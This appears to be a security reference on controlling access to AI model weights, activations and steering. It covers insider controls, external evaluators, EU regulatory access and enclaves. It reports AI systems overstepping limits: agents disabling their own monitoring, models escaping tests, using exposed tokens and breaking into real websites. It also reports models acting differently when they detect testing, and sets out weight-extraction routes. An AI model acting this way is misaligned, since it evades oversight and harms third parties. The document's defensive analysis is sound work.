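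Separation of duties gives different steps of a job to different roles. A researcher would build Larkfield's formality vector, a safety tester would run the release test, and a reliability engineer would install the exact file that passed. Two researchers under the same deadline might approve each other's work too readily, but the tester has less reason to. If the engineer installed a different file, the mismatch would show.

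Temporary access stops people from keeping permissions they no longer need, but it doesn't prevent misuse before those permissions expire. Under RAND's level 3, nobody has persistent access, and people must renew their permissions periodically. Anthropic's approvals expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators credentials that expire. Such credentials also suit a developer's own staff, because staff often change projects.

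Emergency access lets one engineer act at night when nobody is awake to approve. It is also the obvious way to bypass the approval rule, and Anthropic lists reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as work still to do. Larkfield can reduce the risk by limiting emergency access to stopping a service or returning it to the last approved version. Installing a new vector would still take two people. The system should alert the security team immediately and end the access after an hour, and on the next working day someone else should review what the engineer did.

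### Interfaces that keep the weights in place

Staff can use a model's weights without being able to copy them. At level 3, RAND requires all access to the weights to go through an interface hardened to make copying difficult, and suggests three kinds of such interface.

| Interface | What a user can do | What hinders theft | Most people allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed functions | Run operations that the security team has certified | The operations are hard to abuse for extracting weights | No fixed number, but only people with a concrete need |
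| Output limit | Run any code beside the weights | Results leave the server very slowly | 100 |
| Isolated room | Run any code and see unlimited results | No network, and no electronic devices in or out | 50 |

Only 20 people may have the ability to make full copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Certifying a function is difficult because even one that seems harmless can expose the model's weights. If a function returned a single weight per call, a user could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model. RAND notes that an engineer could also extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any measure of error the engineer chooses. The certified functions that RAND proposes for research return results from the model's final layer and gradients for its inputs. An interpretability researcher who wants to read or steer layer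 40 would need further functions, each with its own review.

RAND's example of an output limit is less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It advises defenders to assume that a thief would accept four bits per weight, because compressed models still perform well. Larkfield's weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits but only 35 GB at four, so the company's limit of 1 GB a day would delay a thief by 35 days instead of the 140 estimated earlier.

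### Theft and tampering

RAND's study covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights, and explicitly excludes the model's integrity. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to a developer's methods and know-how and lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain them, but it too is about disclosure. Anthropic's security standard also focuses on stolen weights.

Many controls against theft monitor only what leaves a server, so they can miss tampering, which starts with something going in. A steering vector for one layer of Larkfield's model is 16 KB, about two million times smaller than the compressed weights, and a limit on output would not slow its arrival. RAND's second interface would let 100 people run any code on the same server as the weights. That is tolerable on a research copy, but on a server that the public uses, any of them could change the model's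 answers without taking any data out.

Developers could extend several existing controls to cover tampering. Anthropic requires changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure to be cryptographically signed, and it requires additional reviews for some of those changes. A steering setting in an ordinary configuration file might fall outside that rule, so developers should classify steering settings, prompts and safety filters as sensitive wherever they are stored.

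The published commitments are also weakest for the people with the most access. Anthropic's standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. By that definition, an interpretability researcher who can request a session with the model is a sophisticated insider, whatever their skill or intentions. Two-person approval still hinders them, but Anthropic doesn't commit to stopping them. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes whether the company meets the standard at all.

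OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's changes after its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI says it is further restricting access to weights, isolating risky workloads from the internet and one another, and clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These measures would make some tampering harder, but the post includes no rule on which employees may alter a model's activations.

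### The change to Grok's prompt

Few cases of insiders misusing their position at an AI developer are public. US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee in October 2026 over a listening device allegedly planted in a conference room, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The allegation does not involve access to a model.

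The closest case to misuse of a control channel happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Early on 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began telling users on the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions, which told it to give a specific response on a political topic. This was an edit to a text prompt rather than steering, and nothing in xAI's account suggests that anyone touched the model's activations or weights.

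The problem was visible in Grok's public replies. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, but did not say what happened to the staff involved. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change. xAI later blamed the same change for answers in which Grok doubted the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

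VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes three remedies that xAI planned: publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, adding checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and setting up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed. The company did not specify the checks. In July 2025, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism (2025)*, which appears on a US senator's website, asked xAI which checks it had put in place.

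xAI had a review process, and it failed because somebody could get around it. A deployment system that refuses any prompt without a second person's approval would have been harder to evade than a process that relies on employees to follow it. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders spot this kind of change if the published text matches what the service runs. It would not reveal a steering vector. The Grok change was also crude enough for ordinary users to see. A vector that slightly favoured one political position might run for months.

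### AI agents as privileged users

AI agents now write much of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of their research, including work on the models themselves. An agent that runs steering experiments or repairs a server needs some of the same access as a person in that job. It often gets more than it needs, because the simplest way to set up an agent is to let it use the credentials of the engineer who started it.

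An AI agent may exceed its authority while trying to do what it was told, and most insider controls weren't designed for that. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Contracts and fear of dismissal don't restrain an agent as they do a person, and even with clearer instructions, the outcome depends on how the agent reads them. The developer should therefore give the agent credentials that can't be used for forbidden actions.

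That is a strong reason to remove standing permissions. Suppose Larkfield's agents perform 2,000 tasks a day and, in one task out of 10,000, wrongly conclude that they may change the monitoring settings. If every agent always has permission to change those settings, Larkfield should expect an unauthorised change about every five days. If only the 20 daily tasks that involve the settings carry the permission, it should expect one about every 500 days. The numbers are invented, but the improvement depends only on how many tasks carry the permission.

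Each agent should have its own identity, so that Larkfield can revoke its access without locking out an engineer and can tell the agent's actions from the engineer's. Its permission should cover one task and expire when that task ends. The access system should grant that permission, and nothing an agent reads in a file, a chat message or another agent's request should be able to widen it. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents are not discerning enough about whom they collaborate with, and says it is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Until such training is reliable, Larkfield should give little weight to one agent's approval of another's request.

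Using AI agents affects two-person approval. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, which seems a sensible use of people's limited time. But if one copy of a model writes a change and another copy reviews it, they may share a blind spot. For any change to the public model, its filters or its monitoring, at least one approver should be a person who didn't assign the task. No agent should be able to edit its own permissions or the monitor that watches it.

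Agents also work quickly. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but an agent can make many changes in that time. For access to production, it would be safer to suspend the agent's credentials automatically when the alert sounds and restore them after a person has reviewed it. OpenAI says it is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases.

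### What the limits cost

These controls are hardest on people whose work makes models safer. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability research meets none of its three interface standards, because it gives users full access to the weights. If a company adopted level 3, its researchers would have to give up familiar tools or wait for someone to rebuild them. RAND also expects security reviews of sensitive actions to cause significant delays.

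The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such restrictions are worth their drawbacks. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as sharply about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others considered both ineffective and severely harmful to it.

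Both camps could be right, based on Larkfield's own figures. If the company limited exports to 1% of the size of its compressed weights per year, its researchers could export 350 MB in total. That is enough for the activations from all 80 layers for about 267 tokens, roughly one long paragraph of text, or for 175 million computed scores. Only research that exports computed results could continue, so Larkfield would have to provide good tools on the server before imposing the limit.

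Approval rules also vary in how much they slow research. A researcher who tries 20 steering settings in a day and waits 15 minutes for permission to use each one spends five hours waiting. If a colleague instead approves a two-week project on a research copy of the model, the researcher waits 15 minutes once. Approving each experiment separately would add little safety on a research copy, because the experiments don't reach customers and the interface already hinders theft.

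Anthropic says that reviewing code changes has not significantly slowed its engineers. OpenAI says that hardening its research systems took substantial engineering effort, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The two accounts don't conflict, because OpenAI's changes were much broader and followed a serious failure. They suggest that adding controls gradually is less disruptive than adding them after an incident.

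Larkfield should be strictest about copying weights and changing the public model, because few people need to do either and both can cause the most damage. It can be more generous with steering and reading activations on a research copy that holds no customer data. Its 12 engineers could keep their access to the steering tool, with permission renewed for each project. Outside assessors with employee-like access should follow the same approval and expiry rules as employees. If a safety researcher's request still takes weeks to approve, Larkfield should treat the delay as a fault in its security system, since dangerous behaviour will stay in the model if nobody has permission to look for it.

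## Deciding what outside evaluators and regulators receive

Larkfield can work out its employees' permissions from their jobs. An outside evaluator's job is to check the company, which gives the company a reason to grant too little access. The company also has good reason to be careful, because every evaluator is one more organisation that thieves can target. The company and the evaluator usually agree on access by contract, but in the European Union a regulator can now order the company to provide it.

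### Why evaluators want more than text

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the general case for deeper access. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, testers who can only send prompts can try a limited number, which they choose based on their own assumptions. They may also misjudge why the model gave a particular answer, because they don't know how the developer designed the model. The paper proposes giving testers access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer built it.

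A newer argument for deeper access concerns models that can recognise when they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns that such a model could behave well for evaluators and differently after release. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning text of the model o3. Removing its thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't run this experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning before it acts.

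Evaluators also need more than the reasoning text, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. In another analysis, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text and found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned a test.

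Evaluators can use steering to test how a model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Apollo says Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and saw "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior". Apollo does not say how large the increase was. It argues that when a company steers a model in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool.

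The increase in misbehavior could come from the steering itself, since Korznikov and colleagues found that even random steering vectors can weaken refusals. Evaluators can check this by also steering with random vectors of the same strength. If suppressing awareness of the test has a larger effect than the random vectors do, the model's belief about its situation probably matters. An evaluator who only reads the company's results can't run this comparison.

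Evaluators also need enough runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.2% to 24.2%, an evaluator needs about 190 runs with each version of the test. Detecting a fall from 24.5% to 18.6% with the same probability takes about 760 runs per version. If a contract provides a steering tool but only 300 runs, the evaluator could easily get a reassuring result by chance.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. A company may use a model internally long before release, when it could run without authorisation or tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and how its staff respond to warnings. Apollo says tests of the final version couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the problem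 arose much earlier in development.

Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in this argument. The results of earlier visits are better evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that it had done a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research and had also found new vulnerabilities. Testers couldn't have examined these systems through a public interface.

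### What developers could lose

Developers worry about theft of the model, leaks of their methods and tampering. These risks remain even when the evaluator is honest, because an attacker can break into the evaluator's systems and use its access. Hurel and colleagues give a comparable case from ordinary software. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of those companies' data.

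Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. The stolen key was for public models, so it gave the thieves little they couldn't have bought. A key to an unreleased model with its refusals removed would have been far more dangerous.

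Some of the information evaluators see is also sensitive in itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially valuable. Anthropic responds by showing the evidence to outsiders and letting them publish their conclusions.

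These concerns justify controls on where evaluators work and what they can take away, but they are weaker reasons for refusing access entirely. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK government found in 2025 that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because AI companies have no established way to provide it.

### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the main terms. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic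 encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Whether METR can read or steer activations therefore depends on whether Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can.

METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has given up any veto. The company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are better for readers than those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The architecture exception could still complicate white-box work, because a finding about activations may be hard to explain without saying which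 part of the model they came from.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. SE Gyges rejected that comparison a month before the terms appeared, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, holds authority that Anthropic can revoke at will, and is too close to the people it would examine. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

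The October terms answer part of this criticism, because Anthropic can no longer stop an unwelcome report. METR also announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can probably afford more staff. But the arrangement is still voluntary, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Using several evaluators would make one group's social ties matter less, and Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with others.

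### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to some internal systems. The table combines the assessors' announcements with OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

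| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Duration | What it will publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform | Continuing collaboration | Findings as the work progresses |
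| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | First of two planned assessments | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Six weeks from early December | One report, covering released models only |

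According to *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界, researchers who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on the company's devices. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can read the full versions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will state what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's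 executives and then to a board committee.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will see the findings on such models, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing them. This is a serious limit, because Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise from internal use.

The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give its six-person team a similar right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

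METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the training run that the agreement covers. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's pilot is also the one most clearly about activations. In its summary of Apollo's first stage, OpenAI promises checkpoints and tools for independent testing, but doesn't mention the steering tool that Apollo asked for in May.

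OpenAI also expects time to fix problems before findings are published, according to principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow such a delay for a flaw that attackers could exploit. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a safety test doesn't work. In either case, the agreement should set a date when the delay ends.

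### Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

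Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Both descriptions may be accurate, but the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but also concludes that the pilots fall short of the pledge.

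Narrow access can improve security. Under the rule of least privilege, an assessor who checks one set of tests doesn't need every Slack channel. But access is too narrow if it doesn't cover the claim the assessor is supposed to check. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December) reported such a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

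One of the four claims Apollo agreed to assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo can't establish that claim, however good its work on that part of the training. OpenAI would then have to widen the access or withdraw the claim from the assessment. The right to describe the limits publicly is valuable because readers might otherwise take a report on one stage of training as a verdict on all of OpenAI's models.

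The restriction on conversations is harder to defend on security grounds. Assessors often don't know which records to request until an employee tells them about a problem. Having to involve the company first could discourage employees who have something worrying to report.

### What the European Commission can require

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 2026, lets the Commission request a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model, which appears broad enough to cover reading and steering activations. The access can include every level that the provider's employees have, and the text does not make that the upper limit.

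The provider must supply the access within a set time and make sure technical constraints don't materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission may carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

Several provisions protect the provider. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions, so it can't make an open-ended demand. Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert's independence. If the Commission later opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it must generally protect business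 secrets in the file, and the provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

These protections depend heavily on how the Commission applies them. It must assess whether an expert has or can use security protocols, but the article on experts sets no minimum technical standard. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. An expert allowed to read a frontier model's weights would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, so the Commission should require experts to meet at least the security standards that the provider sets for its own staff.

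### The cost of disabling logs

The Regulation also allows the Commission to require a provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

This power makes sense because a provider that could read the Commission's prompts might train the model to pass the tests, or work out what the Commission suspects. Even a list of the layers an expert had examined could show it where to hide a problem.

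But the provider could also use the same logs to detect a thief. Without them, if someone stole an expert's credentials, the provider might be unable to tell whether the account was running tests or copying weights. An insider could also disguise misuse as part of the evaluation. If the Commission changed the model's state and the model later behaved strangely, nobody at the company could check whether the two were connected.

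A provider can reduce these risks without watching the tests. It could run evaluations on a separate copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards, so that the public service stays fully monitored while the copy's logs are off. It could also keep its limit on outgoing data, which can stop a large transfer without recording what an expert did. The limit would need to be high enough for the evaluation, or it would break the rule against technical constraints.

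Someone should still keep a record, and the best candidate is the Commission, which could log its experts' activity and share the relevant part with the provider after a suspected breach. The article that contains the logging power doesn't require this, so a provider should ask for it when the Commission sets the conditions of access. If the Commission refuses both kinds of log, it takes on a risk that the provider can no longer manage.

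### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the more common case, in which a company arranges for evaluators to test its model. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues quote it. Both the Code and the Regulation use the word "appropriate", which the Code doesn't define. Under the Regulation, the Commission decides what is appropriate and can list the components it wants, while under the Code the company makes the first judgment.

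The Code is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators. Apollo Research notes that their "adequate access" covers the model's reasoning, activations, gradients and raw output scores, as appropriate. Apollo proposes that if a company's internal tests relied on a kind of access, outside evaluators should receive something functionally equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

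Under parity, regulators don't have to predict which techniques will matter next year. However, a company that never examined its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them, which could reward companies for doing less internal testing. The Regulation helps close this gap because the Commission can request access to internals even if the company has never studied them.

### Evaluations that reached the internet

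In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations and exceeded the tests' intended limits. In both cases, evaluators were measuring the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in settings that had reduced safeguards and differed from ordinary use.

The first incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The models being tested were supposed to break into three connected simulated environments. AISI had disabled the filters that normally block cyberattacks and deliberately provided internet access so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. It identified 19 events outside the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another company's models.

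In one of those two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it tried to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The instructions had named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but hadn't explained how the models could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

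The second incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' cyberattack skills. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. A model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and found and used credentials there. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular was still investigating and had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

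AISI's test began on 25 July, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour, but AISI didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused its evaluations and later reported that it had added safeguards. It also began writing a guide to running such tests securely. OpenAI promised to review how it approves both internet access and lowered safeguards in outside tests. It also promised to set clearer expectations for isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes moving the company's own training and evaluations to offline environments.

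Neither incident depended on access to activations or weights. The AL1–AL3 scheme places turning off filters at the lowest level of access, so a company that controlled only the higher levels would have missed both. They happened because a capable model had fewer safeguards and a connection that nobody had restricted properly. The RUSI matrix wouldn't have ranked this danger either, because Hurel and colleagues focus on harm caused by people. AISI discovered the problem by monitoring data transfers, which shows why someone has to keep logs during an evaluation.

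### A checklist for granting, limiting and ending access

Hurel and colleagues divide their security controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They base the controls on established principles, including least privilege, need-to-know, minimal data collection, time limits, proportionality to risk, and the assumption that a breach will happen. The checklist below applies these principles to the problems described above.

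| Stage | Step | Kind of control | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granting | Write down the claim to test and the least access that could disprove it | Procedural | Both |
| Granting | Check each evaluator's security, identity and conflicts of interest | Procedural | Both |
| Granting | Agree on redactions, the longest permitted delay and the right to report refused requests | Contractual | Both |
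| Granting | For tests with reduced safeguards, specify permitted systems, internet use and when to stop | Procedural | Both |
| Limiting | Give each person a separate account that opens only the agreed channels | Technical | Developer |
| Limiting | Use a copy of the model with no customer data and no route to the public service | Technical | Developer |
| Limiting | Block the internet by default, and test the block before loading the model | Technical | Whoever runs the test environment |
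| Limiting | Monitor the test, and name someone who can stop it at any hour | Technical and procedural | Both |
| Limiting | Report suspected incidents within 24 hours | Contractual | Both |
| Limiting | Answer requests for more access within a fixed time | Contractual | Developer |
| Ending | Make accounts expire automatically, and require new approval for an extension | Technical | Developer |
| Ending | Delete saved activations, steering vectors and retrained copies that the report doesn't need | Procedural | Both |
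| Ending | Try the old credentials and confirm that they fail | Technical | Developer |

Suppose an outside group wants to know whether Larkfield's model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect it's being tested. The group needs the model's raw reasoning, activations from a few layers and a steering tool on a research copy. It doesn't need to download the weights or see customers' prompts. The group plans to compare the unsteered model, the model with its awareness of testing suppressed and the model with random steering. Each of the three needs 760 runs, so Larkfield must provide enough computing time for 2,280 runs within a six-week visit.

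In the second week, the group finds that the relevant signals are in different layers from the ones it requested, and it asks to switch. Larkfield has promised to answer such requests within two working days, and it approves this one because the new layers reveal no customer data. If Larkfield had refused, the group could have said so in its report. The evaluators' accounts expire after six weeks either way. The morning after they expire, a Larkfield engineer tries to open the steering tool with each account and checks that no evaluator has left behind a second account, a scheduled job or a working API key.

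## Letting outsiders inspect a model without releasing its weights

Larkfield's visiting evaluators could read and steer activations without receiving the weights. A developer can arrange this by offering an interface that runs approved analyses on the developer's servers, inviting evaluators into a secure room, or putting the model and the tests in a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a hardware-protected area that keeps data from the machine's operator and can prove which software it runs.

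### Three arrangements compared

| | Interface on the developer's servers | Secure room at the developer's site | Trusted execution environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the evaluator can compute | Analyses that the developer has approved | Almost anything, including searches through raw activations | Any analysis that both sides approved beforehand |
| Whom the developer must trust | Its own reviewers, who have to spot functions that leak | The evaluators, who will remember what they see | The chip maker, whoever hosts the machine and the reviewers of the code |
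| Whom the evaluator must trust | The developer, to run the right model, report honest results and not copy the tests | The developer, which owns the computers in the room | The chip maker, whoever hosts the machine and the reviewers of the code |
| What can still leak | Facts that add up over many results, and the tests | Whatever people remember or smuggle out, and the tests | Facts hidden in approved results, and anything a software flaw or physical attack exposes |

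The secure room suits exploratory work better than an interface that returns only computed results, but it is slow and expensive, since people have to travel to it.

In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation and several technical options for remote access, and doubted that enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Tlaie has since helped to settle that doubt with a test at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The test captured activations from GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

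Protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the evaluators captured activations. The difference comes mostly from how the capture tool works. Inference software normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with a single command. The capture tool has to turn this shortcut off, so the processor sends far more commands to the GPU, and the enclave encrypts that traffic. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) puts the slowdown at 5–7% for a model of this size, which matches the figure for ordinary use. An evaluator who needs activations should expect a larger slowdown.

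### How an enclave proves what it runs

The proof is called attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works when two parties who don't trust each other share an enclave:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
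2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. If anyone has changed a layer, its hash will be different.
4. The enclave creates a second temporary pair of keys for communicating with the outside.
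5. The developer and the evaluator each send the enclave a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains this number, the hashes and the enclave's public communication key.
6. Each party checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the random number is the one it sent, and that every hash matches the expected value. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
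7. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tests, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.

Ideally, the expected hashes in step 6 come from software that anyone can rebuild from its public source code, producing an identical file with an identical hash. One honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes adding public logs and statements from outside reviewers, which help users who can't rebuild the software themselves. Only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, so both parties have to trust the chip maker for those.

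A valid report proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. The SGLang server that an intruder took over at NEAR AI was running inside protected hardware. Pour Demain's test used vLLM-Lens, one of the steering libraries that can run code when they load a file. An enclave would report the correct hash for that library despite the flaw, so the two parties still need to review the software and disable the unsafe file format.

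The report also doesn't show that the evaluator tested the model the public uses. The enclave can compute a hash of the weights, but the evaluator needs something to compare it with. If Larkfield's public servers also ran in enclaves and reported a hash of their weights, a match would show that the evaluator had tested the public model. Otherwise, the evaluator can only use the hash to check whether Larkfield supplied the same file in two different tests.

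### Why debug status matters

An open debug port would let someone bypass an enclave's protections, so NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs report whether a debugging mode is on. Their three settings for confidential computing, the general name for work inside enclaves, are CC-Off, CC-On and CC-DevTools.

With CC-On, the GPU restricts the two maintenance channels described at the start of this reference. It disables JTAG and limits the server's management controller to anonymous information about the card's health, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). It also turns off performance counters, which measure how the chip spends its time and could let an attacker infer what a program is doing.

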